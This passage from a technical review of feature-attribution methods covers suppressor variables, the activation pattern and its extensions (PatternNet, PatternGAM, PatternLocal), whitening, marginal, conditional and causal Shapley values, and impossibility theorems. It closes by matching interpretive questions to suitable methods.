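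Martin and Haufe show that this mistake can arise even when the scores come directly from the probabilities in the data, without a trained model. In their example, diabetes raises a patient's blood glucose by 40 units, and each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast raises it by 0.4. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. If a patient with a glucose level of 130 ate 100 grams, breakfast explains the result, and the probability of diabetes is well under 1 percent. If the patient ate only 20 grams, the probability is about 99 percent. Among patients with the same glucose level, those who ate more are therefore less likely to have diabetes, so the Shapley values make a large breakfast look protective. Martin and Haufe call this collider bias and equate it with suppression. They define suppressors more broadly than Horst did, including features that carry some information of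 their own.

Such mixed cases are probably common, and they make the sign of a score hard to interpret. Suppose x₂ in the earlier example also contains a little of the target, so x₂ = 0.3z + η₂. On its own, x₂ now predicts the target with 66 percent accuracy, and high values make z = 1 more likely. The best model still gives it a negative weight because it is more useful for cancelling noise, which is an example of Lubin's negative suppression. If the share of the target in x₂ rises from 0.3 to about 0.63, the two effects on its weight cancel and the best weight is exactly zero, although x₂ alone would predict the target with 81 percent accuracy. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the correct score for a suppressor that also carries some information about the target is unclear, except that it should not be zero.

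The model alone is not enough to determine whether a feature is a suppressor. The function x₁ − x₂ is the best model for the first example, where x₂ is pure noise. It is also the best linear model for a dataset in which x₁ is z plus noise, x₂ is −z plus noise, and the two noise terms are independent with equal variance. If that variance is 1, x₂ alone predicts the target with 84 percent accuracy. Integrated gradients gives the same scores in both cases for the same input and baseline. A method has to use the data as well as the model to distinguish them.

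## Attribution from the covariance of features and output

In 2013, Haufe and colleagues proposed a score that uses both the model and the data, so it can distinguish between the two datasets that share the model x₁ − x₂. They call it the activation pattern, or pattern for short. It is the covariance of each feature with the model's output, divided by the variance of the output:

a_i = Cov(x_i, output) / Var(output)

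In the dataset where x₂ is pure noise, the output equals the target and has a variance of 1. The output's covariance is 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so the pattern is (1, 0). In the other dataset, where x₂ contains −z and both noise terms have a variance of 1, the output has a variance of 6 and a covariance of 3 with x₁ and −3 with x₂, so the pattern is (0.5, −0.5).

### Predicting the features from the output

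A linear model's weights have to do two things at once: pick up the signal and cancel the noise. A user who sees only the weights cannot tell how much of each weight serves which purpose. Haufe and colleagues therefore reverse the direction of the model. Instead of predicting the target from the features, they describe each feature as a multiple of the output plus a remainder:

x_i = a_i × output + remainder_i

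All quantities here are measured from their averages. The remainder must be uncorrelated with the output, which determines a_i. Taking the covariance of both sides with the output gives

Cov(x_i, output) = a_i × Var(output) + 0

and dividing by the variance gives the pattern. The same value of a_i minimizes the average squared error when someone predicts the feature from the output, so the pattern is an ordinary regression with the roles swapped. A pattern value of 2 for age, for example, means that the patients' average age rises by about 2 years for each additional unit of output.

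For a linear model, the covariance also follows from the weights:

Cov(x_i, output) = Σ_j Cov(x_i, x_j) × w_j

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the pattern is proportional to the weights, so users can interpret the weights directly. Haufe and colleagues say that features in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

### Why the suppressor scores zero

In the correlated-noise example, x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂, and the best output is proportional to u = x₁ − kx₂, where k = c × s₁/s₂. The two covariances are

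Cov(x₂, u) = c × s₁ × s₂ − k × s₂² = 0

Cov(x₁, u) = 1 + s₁² − k × c × s₁ × s₂ = 1 + s₁²(1 − c²)

The second result is also the variance of u, so the pattern is exactly (1, 0) for any amount of noise and any correlation. With the rescaled weights of 0.703 and −0.711, the pattern is (1.42, 0).

A similar result holds for linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to compute a linear classifier. Let Δ be the list of differences between the two classes' average feature values, and Σ_within the covariance matrix of the features inside each class. The weights are w = Σ_within⁻¹Δ. The covariance matrix for the whole dataset also includes the gap between the classes. If a share p of the examples belongs to one class, it is

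Σ_x = Σ_within + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

Multiplying by the weights gives

Σ_x w = Δ + p(1 − p)Δ(Δᵀw) = [1 + p(1 − p)Δᵀw] × Δ

The expression in square brackets is a single number, so the pattern is proportional to Δ. A feature with the same average in both classes scores 0, however large its weight. In the earlier example where the suppressor had twice the weight of the informative feature, the class averages differ by 3 in x₁ and by 0 in x₂, so the weights (1, 2) become the pattern (1, 0).

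These proofs assume that the model has the best possible weights. If a penalty during training leaves the model with x₁ − 0.8x₂ instead of x₁ − 1.012x₂, it removes too little of the noise, and the pattern is about (1.06, 0.08). If the model ignores the suppressor and outputs only x₁, the pattern value of x₂ is 0.28 because the noise in the two features is correlated, even though x₂ has no effect on the output and is independent of the target.

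In the bank's model, savings have a weight of zero but would get a positive pattern value if people with higher incomes save more. The pattern identifies features that vary with the output, whether or not the model uses them. The weights show whether the bank's formula contains savings.

### What the model adds

When a linear model is fit by ordinary least squares, its errors are uncorrelated with every feature, so Cov(x_i, output) equals Cov(x_i, target). A user could get the same ranking without training a model, by computing each feature's covariance with the target. The two rankings can differ if the model is fit with a penalty or by another method. The pattern then describes what varies with the model's output, including its mistakes.

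Brain researchers use the covariance of features with the model's output. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* computes the covariance of brain connections with the age that a model predicted, and distinguishes this from their correlation with a person's actual age. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the same correction to the weights of brain scan classifiers, but without dividing by the output's variance. Leaving out this division changes the scale of the scores but not their order.

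Because the pattern comes from a regression, users can build assumptions into it. If they expect the signal to appear in only a few channels of a recording, they can add a penalty that sets small pattern values to zero. Haufe and colleagues stress that this differs fundamentally from forcing the model's weights to zero.

### Conditional averages

Covariance captures only straight-line relationships. An M-plot, short for marginal plot, instead shows the average output among the cases that have a given value of a feature:

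m_i(t) = average of f(x) among cases where x_i = t

For the suppressor x₂, the partial dependence plot slopes downward, but the M-plot is flat at zero because the output is independent of x₂. The M-plot for x₁ shows the same expected outputs that conditional SHAP uses when only x₁ is known.

The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), which Zien and colleagues introduced in 2009, reduces this curve to one number, the standard deviation of m_i over the data. The suppressor's curve is flat, so its score is 0. If the curve is a straight line, the score equals |Cov(x_i, output)| divided by the standard deviation of the feature. If the features also have equal standard deviations, FIRM ranks them in the same order as the absolute pattern values.

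FIRM and the pattern can give different scores when the relationship between a feature and the output is curved. If a feature follows a standard normal distribution and the model outputs its square, the covariance is 0 and so is the pattern. But the M-plot is U-shaped, and the FIRM score is 1.41. Both methods still give each coin in the two-coin example a score of 0, because they score each feature separately.

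### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues extended the pattern to deep networks in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2018). A network has no single list of weights, but each of its units computes a weighted sum, u = Σ_i w_i × x_i, before applying a rectifier. The input x_i is the value the unit receives from unit i in the layer below. The method runs the training data through the network, records these values and estimates a separate pattern for each unit.

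A rectifier complicates this because it passes on only positive sums, and the signal may look different in positive and negative cases. Suppose a signal s is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a unit receives x₁ = max(s, 0) + noise and x₂ = max(−s, 0) + the same zero-mean noise. With weights of 1 and −1, their weighted sum is s. The ordinary pattern over all cases is (0.5, −0.5), even though the signal is entirely in x₁ whenever the unit is on.

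The estimator for rectified units therefore averages over the positive cases separately:

a₊ = (E₊[x × u] − E₊[x] × E[u]) / (wᵀE₊[x × u] − wᵀE₊[x] × E[u])

E₊ is the average over cases where u is positive, and E is the average over all cases. In the example, E[u] is 0 and E₊[x × u] is (1, 0), so a₊ is (1, 0). The denominator scales the pattern so that Σ_i w_i × a₊,i = 1.

PatternNet then runs the plain gradient's backward pass with a₊ in place of the weights. Units that are off still pass back zero. The result is an estimate of the part of the input that carries the signal. PatternAttribution multiplies by w_i × a₊,i instead and passes back relevance, starting with the value of the output. Since these products add up to 1, each unit passes on all the relevance it received. This rule is a form of deep Taylor decomposition in which the root point is the unit's input with the estimated signal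 removed.

A single linear unit that computes x₁ − x₂ outputs 1 for the features x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. The basic relevance rule gives these features scores of 3 and −2. With the pattern (1, 0), PatternNet and PatternAttribution both give them scores of 1 and 0.

The correction is less certain to work in a deep network, because the proof that a suppressor scores zero applies to the best predictor of the target, and the units in the middle of a network are not trained individually to predict the target. Gjølbye and colleagues note that both methods have shown weaknesses on nonlinear test images with suppressors.

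### PatternGAM

Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, adapt the pattern to generalized additive models. These models replace each weight with a curve called a shape function, and sometimes include functions of pairs of features. Without the pairs, the formula is

g(output) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

where g converts the output to a scale on which the effects add up, such as log-odds for a probability. Many people consider these models easy to interpret because they can plot every curve. But the curve of a suppressor is not flat, for the same reason that its weight in a linear model is not zero.

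PatternGAM puts the shape function in the place of the feature:

a_i = Cov(f_i(x_i), g(output)) / Var(g(output))

In the example of the squared feature, the shape function is the square itself, so the score is 1 instead of 0. If every shape function is a straight line, f_i(x_i) = w_i × x_i, the score is the weight times the pattern value. A feature with a weight of zero then scores 0 even if it is correlated with the output, whereas the original pattern would give it a nonzero value. If the model has no functions of pairs of features, the scores add up to 1.

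Clark and colleagues add a step because raw shape functions can have any scale, which makes the scores hard to compare. They fit a logistic regression for each feature alone, which stretches or flips its curve to b_i × f_i(x_i) + d_i. They say that the new curves satisfy the statistical association property, which requires that a feature be scored as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. The refit can enlarge a nearly flat curve but cannot change its basic shape.

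Their case study, in which a model predicts death from hospital records in the MIMIC-IV database, found three kinds of misleading curve. The first was for a classical suppressor, a feature with no information about mortality. The second was for a somewhat informative feature that the model used in the opposite direction, as in negative suppression. The third was for a feature that predicted mortality on its own but that the full model did not use.

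### PatternLocal

PatternGAM needs an additive model, and the original pattern gives one score per feature for the whole dataset. Gjølbye and colleagues presented PatternLocal in 2025 to explain single predictions of any model. It has two stages:

1. LIME, Kernel SHAP or a gradient provides weights w for a linear model that approximates the original near the input.
2. PatternLocal runs this linear model on real training examples, gives nearby examples more weight, and computes the pattern from them.

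The formula is

a = Cov_π(h(x), ỹ) / (Var_π(ỹ) + λ)

Here h(x) is a simplified version of the input, such as a list of superpixels, and ỹ is the output of the local linear model. The subscript π means that each example is weighted by a kernel, a function of its distance from the input being explained. The number λ keeps the result stable when there are few nearby examples. Gjølbye and colleagues use the linear model's output instead of the true target because using the target would explain the task rather than the model.

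They illustrate the method with three features built from independent, normally distributed quantities s₁, s₂ and d:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The target is the sign of s₁ × s₂. This is a version of the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, because the answer depends on whether two signs match. The feature x₃ is a suppressor that lets the model recover s₁ and s₂:

f(x) = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

The original pattern gives all three features a score of 0 here, since none of them is correlated with the output over the whole dataset. The gradient is

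(x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃)

At the input (2, 1, 0), this is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor gets the same score as x₁. If s₁, s₂ and d all have variance 1 and every example counts equally, the covariances of the features with the local linear output are (1, 2, 0). The suppressor's covariance is 0 because d cancels in the linear output, x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = s₁ + 2s₂.

### The effect of the kernel

Gjølbye and colleagues claim that the suppressor scores zero for any isotropic kernel, meaning one that depends only on distance. But the derivation in their supplement uses the covariance matrix of the whole dataset instead of the weighted one the formula requires, so it proves the claim only when all examples have equal weight.

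A Gaussian kernel of width h gives each example a weight of exp(−distance²/2h²). The weighted data still follow a normal distribution, with covariance matrix (Σ_x⁻¹ + I/h²)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this matrix by the gradient (1, 2, 1) gives the covariances below. Dividing them by the variance would not change their ratios.

| Kernel width | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (suppressor) | x₃ as a share of x₂ |
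|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples equal | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.89 | 0.03 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 32% |

As the width approaches zero, the share approaches 50 percent, the same as for the gradient. In a very small round neighbourhood, the examples are spread almost evenly in every direction, so the features are almost uncorrelated there. The covariances then no longer reflect the noise that x₃ shares with the other two features.

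Gjølbye and colleagues simulated 2,500 samples from this XOR problem and found that the suppressor's average score was close to zero. A wide kernel would produce that result. Widening the kernel removes more of the suppressor but also draws on examples that have less in common with the input.

### PatternLocal's results

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which simple block shapes determine the class and the rest is noise. Smoothing the noise turns some background pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes and when the shapes could move and rotate. In a further test, they gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. The other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed stable, as one would expect if it removes suppressors.

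When the shapes moved and the noise was smoothed, two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, matched or beat PatternLocal. These filters highlight sharp changes in brightness and never use the model. They did well because the shapes have sharp outlines against a smooth background, so a method can score well on this test without any information about what the model computes.

The other test used brain scans with artificial lesions, and its result depends on which measure is used. The table gives the average distance a map's scores would have to move to land on the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, and the share of the total score that lies outside the lesions. Lower is better for both.

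| Method | Distance, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside lesions, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 0.171 | 0.569 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

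With all scores included, only LIME did worse than PatternLocal. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that the many superpixels with moderate scores caused this, and they consider the comparison using only scores above 0.9 more realistic. In that comparison, PatternLocal has the shortest distance. But integrated gradients and DeepLIFT still place a much larger share of their scores on the lesions, though their results vary widely from scan to scan. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both datasets is therefore too strong. The evidence better supports PatternLocal's advantage over LIME, the method it corrects.

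The researchers also tuned the methods' settings on validation images, using the known correct pixels. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while the plain gradient and DeepLIFT had none. Someone who explains a real model doesn't know the correct pixels, so they would have to choose the kernel width and λ in some other way.

### Whitening the features first

Suppressors help only because features are correlated, so another idea is to remove the correlations before training. Whitening does this with a linear transformation that turns the features into uncorrelated ones with a variance of 1. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 attribution methods with five transformations, with models retrained on the transformed XAI-TRIS images.

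Three of the transformations (sphering, symmetric orthogonalization and optimal signal preservation) brought the average quality of the maps almost back to the level for independent noise. Cholesky whitening, which processes the pixels in a fixed order, helped less. So did partial regression, which predicts each feature from all the others and keeps only the error. The gains varied considerably across attribution methods and model types.

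The calculation for two features gave a different ranking. Clark and colleagues applied each transformation to the correlated-noise example and derived the best weights for the transformed features. Only partial regression gave the second feature a weight of zero. Clark and colleagues don't expect this result to hold with more than two features, because each transformed feature then depends on a combination of all the others.

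Even with two features, a weight of zero on the second feature after partial regression does not mean that the original x₂ has no influence on the prediction. With the earlier numbers, partial regression replaces x₁ with x₁ − 1.012x₂, which is proportional to the output of the best original model. This moves the subtraction of the suppressor from the model into the preprocessing, where an attribution map no longer shows it. The second feature becomes x₂ − 0.281x₁, which now contains part of the target and could predict it alone with 70 percent accuracy.

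Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening does not fundamentally protect against suppressors. If the independent sources of signal and noise in the data outnumber the features, whitening has to mix informative and uninformative parts, and could even make the maps worse.

### Data requirements

A user can compute a gradient from the model and one input, but the pattern and related methods need a representative dataset, which may not be available. For example, a hospital may be unable to share its patient records with the people who check its model. If the user computes the pattern on a different population, the covariances may differ, and a suppressor's score may no longer be zero.

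The estimates are also noisy. Even if a feature is independent of the output, its correlation with the output in a sample of n cases typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 patients and 0.01 for 10,000. With thousands of pixels, some will get sizable scores by chance. PatternLocal's estimates are noisier still because it gives full weight only to examples near the input. The pattern needs only one covariance per feature, while whitening usually requires the covariance of every pair of features, or about 134 million numbers for an image of 128 by 128 pixels.

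Finally, a feature must have the same meaning in every example. In a table, the age column always contains ages, and in aligned brain scans, a given pixel shows roughly the same part of the brain. But in ordinary photographs, the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one image and the sky in the next, so we can learn little about either from the pixel's covariance with the "dog" score. Gjølbye and colleagues name this as a limitation of PatternLocal for natural images.

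## Which conclusions an attribution score supports

For the model x₁ − x₂, integrated gradients gives the suppressor a nonzero score and the pattern gives it zero. Which score is useful depends on what the user wants to conclude. People take a high score to mean one of three things: that the feature carries information about the target, that changing the input would change the model's output, or that changing the feature in the world would change the outcome.

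### "This feature carries information about the target"

Haufe and colleagues base their criticism of current methods on the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if it scores a feature as important only when the feature and the target are statistically dependent:

x_j is important ⇒ x_j and the target are not independent

The property rules out nonzero scores for unassociated features, but it doesn't require a method to find every associated feature. Even a method that gave every feature a score of zero would have the property. Haufe and colleagues therefore call it necessary but not sufficient.

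They argue that checking a model, making discoveries and finding interventions all depend on attribution scores identifying features associated with the target. If accurate models can have high scores on tissue unrelated to cancer, a radiologist cannot conclude from such a score that the model is wrong. A geneticist might run an experiment on a gene that the model only uses to correct another measurement, and a doctor might choose a treatment that does not affect the outcome. Someone searching for confounders must first recognise which features are associated with the target.

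This argument is convincing when the user compares a map with knowledge about the world, but less so when the user is asking only about the model. Haufe and colleagues mention a developer who wants to know which features a model uses so that she can drop the others. In the correlated-noise example, she would drop the suppressor because its pattern value is zero, and the model would become much less accurate.

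### Describing the model or the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take the opposite view. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the model, and treat only the numbers as causes of the output. To measure a number's effect, they change it by hand and draw the others from their usual distribution, which gives the marginal value function. This doesn't require knowing how the features influence each other in the world. On this view, a suppressor's score is justified because entering a different number changes the output.

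The earlier blood pressure model, which subtracts half the patient's age from her blood pressure, shows where the two sides differ. If a clerk enters an age ten years too high, the output falls by 5. If the patient really were ten years older, her blood pressure would also be 5 units higher, so the output would stay the same. Both sides describe the model correctly, but Janzing and colleagues mean the first kind of change, while Haufe and colleagues mean the second when they write that a model of this type is invariant to changes in the suppressor and question whether it "uses" the feature at all.

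In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. They compared the two, which they call interventional and observational, in two experiments.

In the first experiment, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their average one after another, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default. The marginal ranking lowered the log-odds far more. This follows from the arithmetic of a linear model, where a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, exactly the amount the log-odds change when the feature is set to its average. The test also didn't measure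 whether anyone would default less often, and one of the features was age, which no applicant can change.

The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise, then fit a Lasso model, which sets most weights to zero. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones. A Lasso model tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group, while conditional values spread the credit over the group. Marginal values also did better when the researchers replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features.

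A method can therefore be "true to the data" without having the statistical association property. Conditional Shapley values still give the suppressor in the correlated-noise example a nonzero score. The gene experiment could not reveal this problem because the noise was in the simulated response rather than in the genes, so no gene was useful merely for cancelling noise.

### Protected attributes

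The two views lead to different readings when an auditor asks whether a hiring model discriminates. Suppose that half of the applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and that a model predicts their performance at work:

predicted performance = test score + 10 × (1 if in group B, otherwise 0)

In one company, the groups perform equally well, but the test underrates members of group B by 10 points, so the average scores are 60 in group A and 50 in group B. Group membership is a suppressor here. The model uses it to remove the test's bias, so the average prediction is 60 in both groups. In another company, both groups average 60 on the test, but supervisors rate group B 10 points higher. The same formula predicts 60 for group A and 70 for group B.

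Marginal SHAP gives group membership a score of +5 for every applicant in group B at both companies. Haufe and colleagues note more generally that in hiring, a weight on a protected attribute may exploit information about performance or may make the output independent of the attribute. The covariance of group membership with the output distinguishes the two cases. It is 0 at the first company and 2.5 at the second.

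A score of zero is no more reassuring. If the first company deleted the attribute and used only the test score, marginal SHAP would give group membership 0, but group B's predictions would be 10 points lower on average. Conditional SHAP would give it −2.5 for an applicant in group B, for the same reason that it gives savings credit in the bank's model. Chen and colleagues observed this effect in health survey data on 25,535 people, where they trained a linear model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some credit. They suggest using such values to detect hidden dependence on an excluded attribute, but note that a simple correlation analysis can also do this.

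An auditor therefore needs to decide whether the concern is that two people with the same test score get different predictions, or that the groups get different predictions on average. Without using an attribution map, the auditor can check the first by changing the attribute in the input and the second by comparing the groups' average outputs.

### Features that carry information only together

A method with the statistical association property must treat both coins in the two-coin example as unimportant, because neither is informative alone. If heads counts as 1 and tails as −1, the target in that example is the product of the two features. Martin and Haufe raise this objection to methods that look at one feature at a time. (Their printed example uses features that are 0 or 1, whose product is associated with each of them, but the argument holds for −1 and 1.)

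This example also weakens the claim that finding interventions requires the property. If the two features cause the target, reversing the sign of either one always reverses the target, even though neither feature is associated with the target on its own.

One possible fix is to call a feature important if it is associated with the target once some of the other features are known. This definition includes both coins, but it also brings suppressors back in. Wilming and colleagues point out that a suppressor depends on the target once the informative feature is known, which is why the model can use it.

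Another repair is to judge sets of features, counting a set as informative if it is associated with the target and no smaller set inside it is. The two coins form such a set. In the example where x₁ is the target plus noise and x₂ is the noise, x₁ is informative alone, so the pair does not qualify and the suppressor x₂ is not counted as informative. The definition handles both cases, but applying it to 20 features would require checking more than a million sets.

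It also has a deeper problem, which an encrypted message illustrates. Suppose the target is a message of −1 or 1, and the features are a key, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the encrypted text, which is the message multiplied by the key. Each feature alone is independent of the message, but multiplying them recovers it. The probabilities are identical to those in the two-coin example, so any definition based only on the data must treat the key like a coin. But the key is noise that hides the message, and it is useful only for removing that noise from the encrypted text. If the key is 1 in 60 percent of cases instead of 50, the encrypted text alone predicts the message with 60 percent accuracy. The definition based on sets then excludes the key, although adding it still raises the accuracy to 100 percent.

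What distinguishes the coins from the key is the direction of cause and effect. The coins produce the target, while the message and the key produce the encrypted text. Martin and Haufe use this information in cc-Shapley, short for causal context Shapley. Ordinary Shapley values of this kind measure how much a feature improves the prediction of the target when the values of other features are known. Cc-Shapley assumes instead that someone has set those other features by hand, which cuts them off from their usual causes:

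change in prediction = E[target | x_j, do(S)] − E[target | do(S)]

Here do(S) means the features in S have been set this way. If someone sets the encrypted text by hand, the key no longer reveals anything about the message, so the key scores 0. The encrypted text gets half the message's value. Each coin also gets half the target's value, because setting one coin doesn't change its effect on the target. In the breakfast example, the same reasoning gives carbohydrates a score of 0 for diabetes.

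However, the user has to supply a diagram of which variables cause which, and the method assumes that the diagram leaves out no hidden common cause. The scores also may not add up to the whole prediction. In the encryption example, the key and the encrypted text together account for only half of it.

### "Changing this input would change the output"

This claim is only about the model, so suppressors are not an obstacle, but many methods still fail to support it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that satisfy completeness and a property they call linearity. Linearity requires that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get in a model that contained only its own function. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP satisfy both properties.

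Two models that predict loan repayment from income show the difficulty. They give the same predictions at the baseline of 40,000 euros and at the applicant's income of 90,000, with straight lines between the points listed here:

| Yearly income in euros | Model R, percent repaid | Model F, percent repaid |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 70 | 70 |
| 80,000 | 80 | 90 |
| 90,000 | 85 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 90 | 80 |

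Every method that satisfies completeness must give income a score of 85 − 70 = +15 in both models. But a raise of 10,000 euros increases the prediction in model R and lowers it in model F. The example extends to models with more features because, by linearity, adding a function of savings to both models does not change income's score.

The general proof works the same way. Pick any behaviour of the model near the input, such as rising, falling or flat, and any score. Then draw straight lines outside that neighbourhood and adjust their slope until the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline equals the chosen score. Any behaviour can therefore go with any score. The construction has two conditions:

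- The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain these constructed functions. Networks with rectifiers are, but linear models are not.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that has to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the scores alone. Its specificity is the probability of correctly accepting "rising" for the least favourable rising model. Its sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it for the least favourable falling model. The theorem says that

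specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no test based on these scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

For small enough changes, we can answer the question using the plain gradient, since it is positive in model R and negative in model F. The size limit depends on the model, and we can't tell from the gradient when a change exceeds it.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it leaves open whether the scores are informative for the models people actually train. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of curves, f(x) = ax^n − x with a drawn from a bell curve, the sign of the score contradicts the slope at least a quarter of the time for certain baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent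 of its range and compared the change in output with the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. The image tests used samples of ten single pixels, whose individual effects are often tiny, so the result may not carry over to larger regions.

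In both models of the loan example, the +15 correctly accounts for the difference from an applicant who earns 40,000 euros, and arguably a contribution was never meant to predict the effect of a change. But users do read scores as such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, which concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that such a conclusion needs further evidence.

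The theorem describes what users cannot learn from attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness and linearity are compatible, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem does not cover conditional SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result there. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does claim a conflict between requirements, namely that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Here "complete" describes the ranking, not the sum of the scores.

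As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model on changed inputs. In the loan example, one extra run with an input of 100,000 euros distinguishes the two models. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features may change together. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90 percent sensitivity, whether small changes to ten pixels of a watermark affect the output, provided that the output's rate of change has a known limit.

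### "Changing this in the world would change the outcome"

Running the model on changed inputs shows what the model would do, not what would happen to the applicant or patient. In the breakfast example, diabetes raises blood glucose, so glucose is associated with the target. Even cc-Shapley gives glucose a positive score for a patient with a high reading, because it intervenes only on the other features. But lowering the patient's glucose would not change whether she has diabetes. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about a genetic condition that affects behaviour, where treating the behaviour leaves the condition in place.

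Predicting the effect of an intervention requires a structural causal model, which specifies each variable's direct causes and a function that computes the variable from those causes and noise. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a fixed value and leaves the other functions as they are. The new value affects everything downstream of the variable but nothing upstream.

The data alone generally do not determine this model. Bucur (2025) compares a chain, in which x₁ influences x₂, with a fork, in which x₂ influences x₁. In both cases the output depends only on x₂, and the expected value of x₂ given x₁ is the same. Suppose the output is 2x₂, the expected value of x₂ is half of x₁, both features average zero, and the input is x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. In the chain, raising x₁ by 1 in the world raises x₂ by 0.5 on average and the output by 1. In the fork, it has no effect. Causal Shapley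 values, which compute v(S) by intervening on the features in the world, reflect this difference:

| Method | Chain: x₁ | Chain: x₂ | Fork: x₁ | Fork: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Causal Shapley values | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

Marginal values are right for the fork and conditional values are right for the chain, but both stay the same whichever diagram is correct. Many authors call the marginal version "interventional SHAP", a name that is therefore misleading outside the model. The intervention, as Janzing and colleagues describe it, changes the numbers entered into the model.

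In this example, even causal Shapley values explain only the model's output. Finding out whether a higher salary would make an applicant more likely to repay requires a diagram that also includes repayment. If steady employment leads to both high salaries and reliable repayment, a raise might make the bank's prediction more favourable without changing the applicant's behaviour.

Algorithmic recourse is the search for changes that would lead to a better decision. Karimi and colleagues, whose work Haufe and colleagues describe, define it as finding the smallest interventions in a structural causal model that produce the desired output. They show that the general problem requires complete knowledge of the causal model, which observational data cannot provide and users rarely have. They also developed methods for users who know only part of the model. Haufe and colleagues add that a recommendation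 may change the output but leave the target unchanged, because it acts on a suppressor or an effect of the target.

### Matching questions to methods

Freiesleben sorts explanations by whether they are associative or causal, and by whether they concern the model or the phenomenon it describes. Koenig similarly argues that recourse and scientific inference are separate goals that require estimating different quantities. The table applies these distinctions to the methods covered so far.

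| Question | Suitable calculation | What it requires | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this feature alone associated with the target? | Covariance or conditional averages with the target; the pattern for a well-fitted linear model | Representative data | Misses features that are informative only together |
| Do these features together carry information about the target? | Accuracy of models trained on different sets of features | Data and repeated training | Cannot separate causes from suppressors |
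| What accounts for the difference from a baseline? | Integrated gradients or marginal SHAP | The model and a justified baseline | Does not show the effect of a further change |
| Would a tiny change in this input change the output? | Gradient | Access to derivatives | Says nothing about larger changes |
| Would a larger change in this input change the output? | Runs of the model on changed inputs | Access to the model | Costly when many features change together |
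| Do two groups get different outputs on average? | Average output in each group | Data that record group membership | Does not show which features cause the difference |
| Would changing this in the world change the output? | Causal Shapley values or a simulated intervention | The model and a causal model of the features | Depends on the causal model being correct |
| Would changing this in the world change the target? | An experiment, or a causal model that includes the target | Knowledge from outside the prediction model | Often unavailable |

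## Consistency tests

Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, but some of its behaviour is predictable. If the model changes, the map should usually change too. If only the encoding of the input changes, the map should stay the same. Consistency tests compare pairs of maps to check such predictions. (SHAP's consistency axiom is a separate idea.)

### Randomizing the weights and the labels

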